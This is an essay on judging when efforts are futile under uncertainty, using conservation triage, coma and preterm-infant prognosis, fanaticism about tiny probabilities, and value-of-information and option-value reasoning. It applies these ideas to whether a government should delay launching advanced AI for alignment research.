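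They then added a cut-off and raised it in steps of ten percentage points. For comparison, they tried a gentler way of being cautious called variance discounting, which replaces the chance of success *S* with a lower figure:

adjusted chance = *S* − *α* × *S* × (1 − *S*)

The number *α* runs from 0, for an agency that doesn't mind risk, to 1, for one that dislikes it strongly. The term *S* × (1 − *S*) is the variance, a measure of how uncertain the result is. When *α* is 1, a 90% chance counts as 81%, a 50% chance as 25% and a 20% chance as 4%. A risky project loses much of its score, but the agency can still fund it if it is cheap or valuable enough.

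| Level of caution | Species funded with a cut-off | Species funded with variance discounting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 300 |
| 10% | 300 | 300 |
| 50% | 242 | 283 |
| 90% | 128 | 273 |
| 100% | 80 | 267 |

An agency that funded only projects certain to succeed would fund 80, while an agency with no cut-off for the chance of success would fund 300 and expect about 183 to succeed. The first agency would never have to explain a failure, but it would give up more than 100 expected successes. A strict cut-off also excluded many of the species in most danger. To fund about 270 species with a cut-off at 75%, the agency would need NZ$60 million a year, twice the original budget.

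The three islands from the previous section show why the two methods differ so much. With $6 million and no cut-off, the agency would choose Farm Island and Mountain Island, for an expected benefit of 1.08. If it refused any project with less than a 60% chance of success, it could fund only Small Island, for an expected benefit of 0.45, and would have $5 million left over. With variance discounting and *α* at 1, it would choose Small Island and Farm Island, avoiding Mountain Island, the riskiest project, and the expected benefit would be 1.05, only 0.03 less than with no cut-off.

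Tulloch and colleagues do see a case for caution, because an agency that ignores risk may create unrealistic expectations about how many species it will save and may not survive the public reaction if several expensive projects fail. But variance discounting allows for this better than a cut-off does, at least for an agency that mainly wants to prevent extinctions.

A low cut-off did no harm in New Zealand, where the agency still funded 300 species with a cut-off of 10%, presumably because ranking by cost-effectiveness had already excluded almost every project with a very poor chance. A cut-off as low as the doctors' 1% would change a decision only if the possible benefit were enormous compared with the cost. Philosophers have studied such cases at length.

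### Tiny chances of vast benefits

*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) describes a hypothetical donor with $2,000. Spending the money on bed nets would certainly save one person from dying of malaria. The donor could instead fund research into running human minds on an exotic form of matter in the distant future. The research will almost certainly fail, but it has a minute chance of creating infinitely many happy lives. A donor who maximises expected value must choose the research as long as that chance is above zero.

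The problem also arises when the stakes are finite. A one-in-a-trillion chance of saving two trillion people has an expected value of two lives, which is higher than the expected value of saving one person for certain. Philosophers use the word "fanaticism" for the view that a tiny chance of a good enough result is always better than a modest benefit for certain.

One response is to treat very small probabilities as zero whatever the stakes, as Bradley Monton recommends in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). Supporters have never agreed on a cut-off, and *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* lists some of their suggestions. The French naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000 in the eighteenth century because it was the chance of a 56-year-old man dying on a given day, which sensible people ignore. Condorcet, a French mathematician, chose 1 in 144,768, and Monton chose 1 in 2 quadrillion.

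*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows why any such cutoff causes problems. Someone on their deathbed has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket with a 99.9% chance of giving ten years. He then offers 100 years at 99.9% of that probability, and so on. Each exchange multiplies the years by ten and reduces the chance by only a thousandth, so each seems worth making. After 50,000 exchanges, the chance of surviving the night is less than 1 in 10²¹.

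Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory about such choices has an unattractive consequence. Under a "reckless" theory, one should give up any certain benefit for a tiny chance of a large enough one. Under a "timid" theory, one may sometimes reject an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a very slight loss of probability. The only way to avoid both is to accept that one option can be better than a second, and the second better than a third, without the first being better than the third.

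Someone who used expected value with a 1% cut-off would accept 4,602 of the devil's offers and refuse the next. That offer would also multiply the reward by ten, but it would lower the chance of getting it from just above 1% to just below. By then the person would be 99% likely to die that night. A cut-off this low rules out the most absurd gambles but still allows some that most people would find reckless, and a higher one rules out more gambles that are worth taking.

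The result of a cut-off also depends on how people describe the possibilities, as Barrington (2022) argues in *Deontological decision theory*. Suppose researchers have 60 ideas for aligning advanced AI, at most one of which can work, and each has a 0.5% chance of working. Someone with a 1% cut-off who considers the ideas separately will ignore them all. If they instead consider whether any of the ideas will work, the chance is 30%, far above the cut-off. Barrington adds that people who ignore small risks are indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one. With a 1% cut-off, they would pay nothing to reduce a 0.9% chance of disaster to one in a million.

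Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version, called tail discounting, which ranks the possible results from worst to best and ignores a small slice of probability at each end, except to break ties. Dividing one result into many similar ones then makes no difference. But the theory is still timid, and they think it implausibly so. In *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, Cibinel argues that any procedure for deciding which small probabilities to ignore leads to either fanatical choices or circular preferences.

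Another way to avoid fanaticism is to say that value has an upper limit, so that beyond some point extra lives add almost nothing. Beckstead and Thomas object that the value of helping people would then depend on distant events. If enough good things had happened in remote galaxies long ago, the world might already be near the limit, and lifting hundreds of millions of people out of poverty would be almost worthless. Wilkinson makes a similar objection using ancient Egypt.

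Wilkinson concludes that fanaticism is more plausible than the alternatives. He knows that most people find it absurd but thinks their intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1-in-100 chance of being a false match as on evidence with a 1-in-1,000,000 chance. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

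These experiments are better evidence against ignoring chances below about 1% than for fanaticism. They show that people neglect chances that matter, but a person who corrected this mistake could still refuse to bet everything on one chance in 10¹⁰⁰. Every known rule for handling chances that small has serious drawbacks.

There may also be a more practical reason to distrust very small probabilities. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* distinguishes low objective chances from low credences that reflect uncertainty about the world. Anyone can check that a ticket in a fair million-ticket lottery has a one-in-a-million chance of winning. When someone gives a speculative research project the same chance, the figure may mean little more than "very unlikely", and the true chance could be a thousand times lower. Multiplying that figure by an astronomical benefit produces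 a result that is mostly guesswork.

### Whether delaying AI is a long shot

Most of this dispute is irrelevant to a government that sees a 10% or 50% chance that alignment is tractable. Even a 1% chance is well above the range where fanaticism is a worry. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* compares it to the lifetime risk of dying in a car crash, which is about 1 in 100. People wear seat belts against a 1% risk, and doctors refuse CPR with a 1% chance of success. Both can be reasonable, because wearing a seat belt takes almost no effort and CPR is brutal.

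The break-even probability is the cost of an intervention divided by its benefit if it works, so it already takes the cost into account. In the earlier example of a five-year delay, it was 25%. A 1% cut-off could never change that decision, because anyone who weighed the cost would already reject the delay at any chance of success below 25%. A 50% cut-off would make the decision worse, because a government that applied it would reject the delay at a 40% chance of tractability, when delaying was still the better choice.

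A low cut-off could matter to someone who thinks the benefit is far larger. Someone who counts all the future generations that a catastrophe would prevent might value the benefit at 1,000 times the cost, so they would break even at a 0.1% chance of success. They would favour a delay with a 0.5% chance, but a 1% cut-off would rule it out. They should probably worry less about fanaticism than about whether they can tell a 0.5% chance from a 0.05% chance.

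The probabilities are also much smaller for one person than for a whole society. A summary of Petra Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* gives a conservative estimate that spending $1 billion on AI safety would reduce the risk of extinction by at least 1 in 100,000. If the effect is proportional to spending, a donor who gives $100 reduces the risk by about one in a trillion. Under Condorcet's cut-off, the $1 billion programme would be worth considering, but each of the ten million people who could fund it with $100 would have a reason not to. A government considering a delay decides for everyone, so the larger probability applies.

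Such a government cannot use the hundred-case rule, because nobody has delayed advanced AI 100 times or tried to align 100 superintelligent systems. A shorter series would prove very little. If ten serious alignment programmes failed, and they were as alike and as independent as the medical rule assumes patients are, the success rate of such programmes could still be as high as 26%. Alignment programmes are less alike than patients and often share ideas and staff, so ten failures might amount to only two or three independent ones. A single success would also be enough to show that alignment was possible.

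The Texas procedure may be more useful than the medical definitions. A developer that wants to launch a system has an interest in concluding that more alignment research would be futile, much as a hospital may want to free a bed. Outsiders could review that conclusion, and the developer could delay the launch until they finished. But people who disagree with a decision to launch dangerous AI have no alternative, whereas a family in Texas can look for another hospital if the review goes against them.

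## How a verdict of hopelessness can make itself true

Doctors who call a treatment futile usually rely on how earlier patients fared, but some of those patients may have died because their own doctors gave up on them. Mertens, King and colleagues (2022), in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, give the example of Hans, who is in a coma after a cardiac arrest. Tests suggest severe brain damage, so his doctors and family agree to withdraw life support, and he dies. The decision may well be reasonable, but if the prognosis was wrong, nobody can learn from the mistake, because once life support is withdrawn Hans dies either way.

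A self-fulfilling prognosis is a prediction that brings about the outcome it predicts. Doctors think patients with a certain condition have little chance of survival, so they stop treatment early, and nearly all of these patients die. Other doctors then see that the survival rate is close to zero and stop treatment even sooner. The same can happen to an endangered species or a research programme. A low estimate of the chance of success leads to a small budget, which leads to failure, and people take the failure as proof that the estimate was right.

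But the failure proves very little, because a patient who depends on life support will almost certainly die once doctors withdraw it, whether or not he could have recovered. By Bayes' rule, a doctor who was 90% sure that Hans could not recover should still be 90% sure after Hans dies.

### Why a bad test can look perfect

Suppose 40% of the comatose patients at a hospital would recover if doctors kept treating them. The hospital has a careful test for hopeless cases, which is correct for 90 of every 100 patients it identifies. Choosing patients at random would be correct for 60 of every 100. The table shows the share of hopeless verdicts that would appear correct under each method, assuming that every patient dies after doctors withdraw treatment.

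| Doctors withdraw treatment from | Careful test | Names from a hat |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 90% | 60% |
| A random half of the patients judged hopeless | 95% | 80% |
| Every patient judged hopeless | 100% | 100% |

If doctors act on every verdict, the hat and the careful test both look perfectly accurate, and the hospital could collect records for decades without discovering the difference between them.

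### Coma after cardiac arrest

Real hospitals are often closer to the bottom of that table than the top. Among the German patients in *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients*, almost all deaths from brain injury came after doctors withdrew care. Doctors also limited treatment early for about a third of the patients whose prognosis was uncertain.

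In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how many such patients might have recovered. They studied 2,391 people who were unresponsive after resuscitation at one American centre. Of these, 620 regained consciousness and left hospital alive, and 340 were brain-dead or still unresponsive at discharge. The other 1,431 died after doctors withdrew life support, or died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest, so nobody knows how they would have fared with the fullest possible treatment.

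A panel of three or four specialists, drawn from a group of 38, reviewed each of these 1,431 deaths. Each specialist estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital if life support had continued. At least one specialist put the chance at 1% or more for 64% of the patients, but every specialist on the panel did so for only 16%. For 86% of the patients, every specialist put the chance below 10%.

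Most of these patients would therefore probably have died anyway. Still, even an average chance of 2% would mean about 29 recoveries among 1,431 people. The specialists may also have been too pessimistic, because they knew the patients had died and because they had trained in hospitals where withdrawal was common. They did recognise likely survivors when Elmer and colleagues gave them 30 cases of patients who had recovered and hid the outcomes. But no one can run the same check on patients who died after a withdrawal.

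Doctors may also be withdrawing life support too early. When they withdrew it because they expected a poor neurological outcome, about a quarter of the withdrawals came within 37 hours of the cardiac arrest. More than half of the patients who recovered were still unconscious at 37 hours, and a quarter took longer than 91 hours to wake.

Better evidence comes from patients whose doctors keep treating them. *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) followed 101 patients at eight German hospitals. All were still comatose three days after a cardiac arrest, and none had life support withdrawn in the first four weeks. A year later, 33 had no more than moderate disability.

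Some early tests were wrong about these survivors. In the first week, 5 of the 29 survivors tested had no eye reflexes, which is normally a bad sign. By the end of the second week, only 1 of 33 lacked them. None of the 16 patients with at least two bad test results in the second week made a good recovery.

With only sixteen patients, the true recovery rate could still be as high as about 17%. But Goetze and colleagues cite larger studies from South Korea and Italy, in which withdrawal was rare or did not happen, and these also found no mistaken verdicts when two recommended tests agreed. A verdict based on several tests over two weeks therefore deserves much more trust than one based on a single early test. But it also applies to fewer people, since fewer than a quarter of the patients who did badly in the German study had two bad results by then.

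### Infants on the edge of survival

A full-term pregnancy lasts about 40 weeks, and doctors have long disagreed about whether to treat infants born at 22 or 23 weeks. In *Between-Hospital Variation in Treatment and Outcomes in Extremely Preterm Infants*, Rysavy, Li and colleagues (2015) studied 4,987 infants born at 24 American hospitals between 2006 and 2011. They counted an infant as actively treated if doctors tried at least one potentially lifesaving measure, such as help with breathing.

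| Week of birth | Actively treated | Survival of all infants | Survival of treated infants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 22.1% | 5.1% | 23.1% |
| 23 | 71.8% | 23.6% | 33.3% |
| 24 | 97.1% | 54.9% | 56.6% |
| 25 | 99.6% | 72.0% | 72.3% |

Every untreated infant died within a day. When that happens, overall survival is simply the share of infants treated multiplied by the survival rate among them:

0.221 × 0.231 ≈ 0.051

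Parents who heard that 5% of infants born at 22 weeks survive might reasonably have declined treatment. But the survival rate was that low partly because doctors had treated fewer than a quarter of these infants.

Treating every infant would probably have saved between 5% and 23% of them. The 23% figure assumes that the untreated infants had the same chances as the treated ones, which is probably too optimistic because the untreated infants tended to be in worse condition at birth. If none of the untreated infants could have survived, treating everyone would have saved only 5%.

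Comparing hospitals helps separate the effect of treatment from that of an infant's health, because health affects where an infant is born less than it affects whether doctors treat it. Four of the 24 hospitals treated no infants born at 22 weeks, while five treated every infant born from 22 to 26 weeks. After adjusting for patient differences, Rysavy and colleagues found that treatment rates accounted for 78% of the variation in survival between hospitals at 22 and 23 weeks. At 25 and 26 weeks, when nearly every infant received treatment, treatment rates accounted for almost none of the variation.

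Survival has since risen as hospitals have treated more of these infants. *Artificial Womb Technology for Extremely Premature Neonates* reports that survival at 22 weeks in Sweden rose from 10% in 2004–2007 to 39% in 2014–2019. In Japan, doctors resuscitated 85% of infants born at 22 weeks between 2018 and 2020, and 63% of those survived.

*National Survival Rates among 22-Week Live Births in the United States* (Jaber, Tran and colleagues, 2026) covers 4,994 infants born between 2019 and 2022. A year after birth, 34% of the actively treated infants were alive, compared with 8.6% of the others. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of treatment. The measures that counted as active treatment included admission to intensive care and more than six hours on a ventilator, so some infants may have died too soon to be counted as treated.

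*Association of Active Postnatal Care With Infant Survival Among Periviable Infants* (Silva, Shukla and colleagues, 2023) found only a moderate correlation between regional rates of active care and survival at 22 weeks. Survivors are also often left with lasting harm. According to HealthDay's *Large Difference in Survival Seen for Preemies* (2024), about 25% of American infants born at 22 weeks between 2020 and 2022 survived, but only 6.3% survived without severe complications. Parents can reasonably refuse treatment on those odds, but they need to know the odds for infants whom doctors treat.

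Rysavy and colleagues had records of 129 infants born before 22 weeks of pregnancy, all of whom died within 12 hours. Doctors had treated only two of them, and two failures are compatible with a success rate as high as 78%. Counting all 129 deaths as failures of treatment would wrongly satisfy the rule that a treatment is futile after 100 failures in a row.

*Outcomes of Infants Born at 21 Weeks' Gestational Age* (Hyland, Mat and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors at the University of Iowa later tried to resuscitate 17 infants born at 21 weeks, and six (35%) survived to leave hospital. The doctors chose which infants to treat, and 17 is a small number, so the survival rate may be well above what other hospitals could achieve. The result still shows that the 129 deaths were a poor guide to what treatment could do.

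Publishing such comparisons may help break the loop. Boghossian, who studied American births from 2014 to 2023, says in a University of South Carolina account that active treatment and survival rose most among babies born at 22 weeks. Boghossian credits better technology, new guidelines and publications about the differences between hospitals.

### Species that donors have given up on

Wiedenfeld and colleagues oppose triage in *Conservation resource allocation, small population resiliency, and the fallacy of conservation triage*. They think conservationists make a similar mistake about small populations. The Española giant tortoise of the Galápagos was down to 15 animals in 1974, but captive breeding and releases have raised the number to well over 1,500. Scientists rediscovered the Lord Howe Island stick insect in 2001, after believing it extinct for 80 years. They found 24 insects, and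 zoos have since bred more than 14,500. One tree species had a single surviving plant and now has hundreds.

Yet donors and officials have privately told some members of the group that they will not support certain species because those species cannot recover. Their examples include the Sumatran rhinoceros and the vaquita, a small porpoise that lives only in Mexico's Gulf of California.

The vaquita's numbers look hopeless. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Mexico Eviscerates Vaquita Protections* (2026) puts the population at nearly 600 in 1997 and about 10 now. Rojas Bracho (2022) reports that fewer than 20 remained in 2018 and that the population was falling by 47% a year. At that rate, fewer than one would have been left by 2023.

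But some vaquitas survive. Sea Shepherd (2025), a conservation group that took part in the 2025 survey, reports a 67% probability that observers saw between 7 and 10 different animals, including at least one or two calves. The estimate for the previous year was 6 to 8. The animals in earlier surveys looked healthy, and the only known threat to the species is drowning in gillnets, the long mesh walls that fishers use to catch shrimp and a large fish called the totoaba.

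Mexico permanently banned gillnets nearly ten years ago. Scientists from the survey told Inside Climate News that weak enforcement and a lack of alternative fishing gear had let fishers keep using them, even inside the vaquita refuge. The committee responsible for the vaquita's recovery met officially only once during the previous president's six-year term, according to the IUCN Cetacean Specialist Group's *International Vaquita Recovery Team Reconvenes*.

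Reuters' *Mexico shrinks protected area as world's rarest porpoise battles extinction* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the government cut the area of the gillnet ban by 86%, to 1,562 square kilometres. President Claudia Sheinbaum said the change would protect wildlife while letting fishers earn a better living. If the vaquita now dies out, people may remember it as impossible to save. Its extinction would be weak evidence for that, because nobody has fully enforced the ban.

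A donor might still be right to refuse. Suppose an enforced ban would have a 70% chance of saving the vaquita, but there is only a 10% chance that the government will enforce it. A donor who cannot influence enforcement should multiply the two to get a 7% chance of success. The government controls enforcement, so it should use the 70% figure. It would be circular for the government to give up on the vaquita because it expects its own enforcement to be poor.

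### The rescues that failed

Successful rescues can mislead people too. Suppose conservationists try to save 100 species with fewer than 50 members each, and eight recover. An article about those eight would be accurate and encouraging, but it could lead readers to overestimate the chance of success, which was only 8%. Drawing conclusions from the survivors while overlooking the other cases is called survivorship bias.

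Wiedenfeld and colleagues give many recoveries but no count of failed attempts. Their main point was that a small population does not always doom a species, and their examples are enough to show that. The examples are much less useful for estimating how likely the next rescue is to work. The tortoise and the stick insect also bred well in captivity, and other species may not.

Many other cases are less encouraging. *Coping With Constraints* (2018) cites the Christmas Island pipistrelle, an Australian bat that is now extinct, as an example of what can happen when conservation starts late. The California condor, the red wolf and the black-footed ferret continued to decline after the United States listed them as endangered in 1967, and all three were still endangered half a century later. These cases are hard to interpret without knowing what people tried and when. The bat may have been beyond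 saving, or an earlier attempt might have worked.

### Getting a better estimate

An estimate of the chance of success should count every serious attempt, including the failures, and leave out cases in which nobody tried. The estimate will be too low if it includes cases that were given up as hopeless, and too high if it includes only successes. Rysavy and colleagues make a similar recommendation for counselling parents, which is that hospitals take account of which infants in their statistics received treatment.

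This only works if someone records the effort. For a patient, the record should include what doctors tried, when they stopped and why. For a species, it should distinguish a ban that officials enforced from one that existed only on paper. The records should also describe how doctors and conservationists chose their cases, because they may pick the most promising ones.

When the verdict is in real doubt, the best remedy is to keep trying long enough to find out. The protocol for *TEMP-CARE*, a trial of fever treatment after cardiac arrest, requires this. Under *Fever management with or without a temperature control device*, doctors who expect a poor outcome may not withdraw life support for that reason until a specialist has assessed the patient, at least 72 hours after the patient joins the trial. The specialist does not know which treatment the patient received and gives no advice on withdrawal.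 The rule has exceptions for patients who had refused such care in advance and for those with irreversible organ failure.

Continuing treatment can be a heavy burden. Of the 101 patients in the German study, 43 died within a year and 25 survived with serious disability. Some families would refuse that risk for a one-in-three chance of a good recovery. Continuing makes most sense when the tests disagree or few doctors have seriously tried the treatment, because there is more to learn. When several reliable tests agree after two weeks, doctors are unlikely to help the patient or learn much by continuing.

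### The estimate an AI delay needs

To decide whether to delay launching an AI, a government needs to estimate the chance that alignment will succeed given the delay and the research it would fund. The chance of success on present effort is already included in the risk of launching now, which is the baseline the government compares the delay against.

Confusing the two can reverse the decision. Suppose a government thinks five more years of research at today's level would have a 10% chance of making enough progress, but a much larger programme would have a 40% chance. Given the earlier break-even point of 25%, it would launch now if it used the 10% figure. If it planned to fund the larger programme, it should use the 40% figure and delay, leaving aside the cost of the research. If it launched and the system caused a disaster, people might conclude that alignment had always been impossible,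 even though nobody had tried the larger programme.

Past failures should also count for less when the effort was small. In the first section, one failed project lowered a funder's credence that alignment was tractable from 40% to 25%. If the project had been small enough to be a tenth as likely to succeed, whether or not alignment was tractable, its failure would have lowered the credence only to 39%.

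The chance that a larger programme would succeed is hard to estimate because researchers can't compare our world with one that delayed AI and spent ten times as much on alignment, the way they can compare hospitals. Supporters of a delay may imagine an ideal programme that no government would pay for, so the estimate has to reflect the research that would really happen. If the government is 50% sure that the extra funding will follow, its overall estimate is halfway between 10% and 40%, which is exactly the break-even point of 25%.

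## What it is worth to find out first

A government at the break-even point has no reason to prefer a five-year delay to launching now. But it could first try to find out whether alignment is tractable, and it has more to gain from the answer than a government that is already fairly sure.

Decision theorists call this gain the value of information, meaning how much better someone expects to do by learning something before choosing. *When do we need more data?* (Canessa, Guillera-Arroita and colleagues, 2015) explains the calculation with an imaginary species of frog. All 100 frogs live in one place, and managers could move 50 of them to a new site that may have a deadly fungus. If they move the 50, they expect 135 frogs in ten years if the site is clean and 55 if it is infected. If they leave the frogs alone, they expect 100.

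The managers think the site is 50% likely to be infected, so moving the frogs has an expected result of 95 and they should leave them. If they could find out for certain, they would move the frogs to a clean site and otherwise do nothing, for an expected result of 0.5 × 135 + 0.5 × 100 = 117.5. The answer is therefore worth 17.5 frogs. In general:

value of perfect information = E[max *V*(*a*, *s*)] − max E[*V*(*a*, *s*)]

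*V*(*a*, *s*) is the result of taking action *a* when the world is in state *s*. E is the expected value, and max means choosing the best action. The managers learn the state before choosing in the first term but not in the second.

Real tests make mistakes. The managers could test other amphibians at the site, but one test detects the fungus only 73% of the time and gives a false alarm 6% of the time. After a negative result, the chance of infection is still 22%, which is low enough to make moving the frogs worthwhile. After a positive result it is 92%, so they should stay. The formula for a fallible test with result *x* is:

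value of imperfect information = E[max E(*V*(*a*, *s*) | *x*)] − max E[*V*(*a*, *s*)]

The managers now choose the best action for each test result and average over the results. The test is worth 10.4 frogs, or 59% of the value of a perfect answer.

### When the answer would change nothing

Information has no value if it could not change the decision. If the managers had initially put the chance that the site was infected below 6% or above 74%, they would have made the same choice after either result, so the test would have been worthless.

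This happens often, at least in simulations. Holden, Akinlotan and colleagues (2024), in *Why shouldn't I collect more data?*, generated random problems with two actions and two possible states of the world. In half of them, one action was at least as good as the other in both states, so learning the state was worth nothing. They also proved that the value of information in such problems is never more than half the largest gap between the two actions' results. In the AI example, the largest gap is 15, between delaying and launching when alignment is tractable, so a perfect answer is worth at most 7.5. The actual maximum is 3.75, for a government at the break-even point of 25%.

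Information can also affect choices other than the one it was meant for. Kate Helmstedt and colleagues list fifteen reasons to monitor wildlife, including attracting funds and building public support, according to Mongabay's *Conservation collects more data than ever. What is it for?* (2026). They still advise that monitoring may not be worth its cost if nobody can say which decision it would change. Evidence about alignment might persuade a rival country to join a delay, even if it didn't change the mind of the government that paid for it.

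The value of research also depends on how many people the decision will affect. In *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (2021), Jackson, Johnson and colleagues recommend multiplying the expected benefit per person by that number, then comparing the total with the cost of the study. A decision to launch advanced AI would affect everyone, so research with only a small chance of changing it could be worth a great deal.

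### A delay in two stages

In the example from the first section, a five-year delay costs 5 and brings a gain of 20 if alignment is tractable. For a government that puts tractability at 20%, committing to all five years is worse than launching now:

0.2 × 20 − 5 = −1

Now suppose that the government commits to only one year, at a cost of 1, and that research during that year reveals whether alignment is tractable. If it is, the government pays for the other four years and ends up 15 better off. If it is not, the government launches and has lost only 1:

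0.2 × 15 − 0.8 × 1 = 2.2

The government should therefore reject a five-year commitment but accept a one-year delay that it can extend. Committing to only one year at first lowers the break-even probability from 25% to 6.25%, at which a 1-in-16 chance of gaining 15 balances a 15-in-16 chance of losing 1.

An immediate answer would be worth 3 to this government, 0.8 more than an answer that requires a delay. If researchers could answer the question before the system was ready to launch, the government would get the full 3 and pay only for the research. This is a good reason to fund alignment research early, even for people who doubt a delay would be worthwhile.

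A single year is unlikely to settle the question. Suppose instead that researchers make visible progress 80% of the time if alignment is tractable and 10% of the time if it is not. The government continues if it sees progress and otherwise launches. It will see progress with probability 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 24%, and its credence that alignment is tractable will then rise to 0.16/0.24, or 67%. Without progress its credence will drop to about 5%. The expected value of the plan is:

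0.16 × 20 − 0.24 × 4 − 1 = 1.24

There is an 8% chance that the government will pay for four more years and get nothing, and a 4% chance that it will launch when more research would have worked. The plan is still better than launching immediately.

The next table compares the plans for governments with different starting estimates. All values are relative to launching now.

| Chance that alignment is tractable | Commit to five years | One year, then a certain answer | One year, then continue only if there is progress |
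|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −3.00 | 0.60 | −0.08 |
| 20% | −1.00 | 2.20 | 1.24 |
| 40% | 3.00 | 5.40 | 3.88 |
| 60% | 7.00 | 8.60 | 6.52 |

A government that starts with an estimate of 60% would do better to ignore the fallible signal. A year without progress would lower its estimate to 25%, but by then it would have paid for the first year, and the other four would be worthwhile at any estimate above 20%. It would continue whether or not it saw progress, so the signal would be worth nothing. The signal is useful only to governments whose starting estimate is between about 11% and 53%.

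Moore, Walker and colleagues (2017), in *Two-step adaptive management for choosing between two management actions*, studied how much of a fixed budget managers should spend on a trial before choosing an action. As measurements became less precise, it was best to spend a larger share on the trial, until a point where it was best to spend nothing. Near that point, a small difference in precision can determine whether a trial is worth funding. Two governments with similar views about alignment might therefore reasonably disagree about whether to pay for a year of research at all.

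### Waiting before an irreversible step

The one-year plan works because the government can still launch later, whereas it could not undo a launch. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and also Claude Henry, showed in 1974 that keeping a choice open in this way can have a value of its own. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives the example of a country deciding whether to clear a forest for farmland. Clearing the forest would mean losing it, but if the country waits, it can learn what the forest is worth and still clear it later.

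Economists later applied similar reasoning to business investment. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, Pindyck (1990) considers a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 now, but from next year the price will be either $150 or $50, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10%, building now is worth $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386, so being able to wait is worth $86. Building now would be right if the owner could not build later. It would also be right if the factory cost less than $642, because the income lost by waiting would then outweigh the chance to avoid a mistake.

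Fisher (1997) proved in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that the environmental and business versions of this idea are mathematically equivalent. In both, postponing a decision has this extra value only if the decision-maker learns something in the meantime.

The decision is harder when waiting also causes irreversible losses. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, gives the example of a pollution policy that would cost an unrecoverable $2 billion and prevent an expected $2.5 billion of damage. Waiting is still better by $87 million if people will learn in ten years which of two possible levels of harm is the true one, the higher being three times the lower, because they may discover that they don't need the policy. If the pollutant breaks down at 1% a year instead of 2%, and so stays in the environment longer, adopting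 the policy now is better by $162 million.

Launching or delaying AI can also cause irreversible losses. A superintelligent system may be impossible to recall after launch, but people whom earlier AI would have saved would die during a delay. A short delay keeps more options open than a launch does, because a government that waits a year can still launch. This advantage depends on the delay being temporary. If a permanent delay would be 20 worse than launching now, a 10% chance that the first year's delay became permanent would cancel out the government's expected gain of 2.2.

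Some temporary restrictions seem worthwhile. *A Real Option Approach* models logging in central Labrador, Canada, where caribou depend on the forest. In the model, temporary logging bans did not have to last long to greatly reduce the caribou's risk of extinction, and they increased the value of the forest. But a planner can let loggers back in as the forest changes, which is probably easier than restarting AI development under an international treaty.

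Adding an extra allowance for irreversibility to a calculation like the one above, as people sometimes do, would count the same thing twice, because the figure of 2.2 already includes the benefit of being able to launch later, and the yearly cost of 1 already includes the lives lost. The extra value of waiting can be fairly small. The OECD cites a study of tropical forest in Costa Rica in which uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forest was worth.

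### The price of learning

Conservationists often have to learn about a species while it is disappearing. Canada closed British Columbia's fishery for northern abalone, a shellfish of North America's Pacific coast, in 1990, but the species has not recovered, largely because of poaching. Officials could protect the habitat it most needs, but first they have to find it. *Timing of Protection of Critical Habitat Matters* (Martin, Camaclang and colleagues, 2016) examines how many years officials should spend on surveys before they start protecting that habitat.

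Researchers simulated an abalone population over 50 years under five assumptions about how quickly surveys would improve the map of its habitat. Protection would cut poaching by 75% inside the chosen area but would not begin until the surveys ended. When poachers took between 10% and 30% of the abalone each year, officials did best to survey for three to seven years before starting protection if they learned quickly, and for 10 to 14 years if they learned more slowly. When poachers took 40%, there was little time to learn at any speed, and officials did better to protect the habitat quickly with a poor map.

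The exact numbers of years are not very reliable, because Martin and colleagues had to assume how fast surveys improve a map. They also assumed that officials could not resume surveys after protection began. If officials could, they would have less reason to delay protection. But the general result is convincing, since a better map is no use once the abalone are gone.

Martin and colleagues also warn that people who benefit from delay often call for more information to put off a decision they dislike. An AI developer could demand ever more proof of danger before accepting a delay, and an opponent of AI could demand ever more proof of safety before agreeing to end one.

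Research can go on until an intervention is no longer possible, as happened with the Christmas Island pipistrelle. This small bat was common on its Australian island in the 1980s, but Mongabay's *Extinction of Christmas Island pipistrelle bat predicted in less than six months* (2009) reports that its numbers fell by 99% between 1994 and 2006, for unknown reasons. Conservationists proposed captive breeding in 2006, but officials put it off until July 2009 for more research. *Choosing optimal trigger points for ex situ, in toto conservation* (Brown, Tambyah and colleagues, 2022) reports that by then nobody could find any bats to capture. The Wilderness Society (2018) reports instead that a searcher saw one last bat fly over his net.

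Discovering the cause of the decline might have helped managers protect bats in the wild. But they could have started captive breeding without knowing the cause, and several related species have bred successfully in captivity. The need for more research into the cause was therefore a poor reason to postpone capturing the bats.

Martin, Nally and colleagues compare the bat with the orange-bellied parrot, another Australian species in rapid decline, in *Acting fast helps avoid extinction*. When researchers predicted in 2009 that the parrot would soon be extinct in the wild, its recovery team, which had existed since 1986, took one day to decide to capture more birds. By 2012 there were nearly 200 in captivity, according to Mongabay's *Island bat goes extinct after Australian officials hesitate* (2012). It is plausible that people act faster when someone already has the job of deciding, though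 two species are too few to prove that the team made the difference.

Acting early can also be a mistake. In 1924, scientists tried to capture the last 14 known toolache wallabies in South Australia and accidentally killed 10 of them. The species was extinct by 1939. Capture worked better for the California condor. Conservationists took 27 birds into captivity in 1987, which led to a population of nearly 500.

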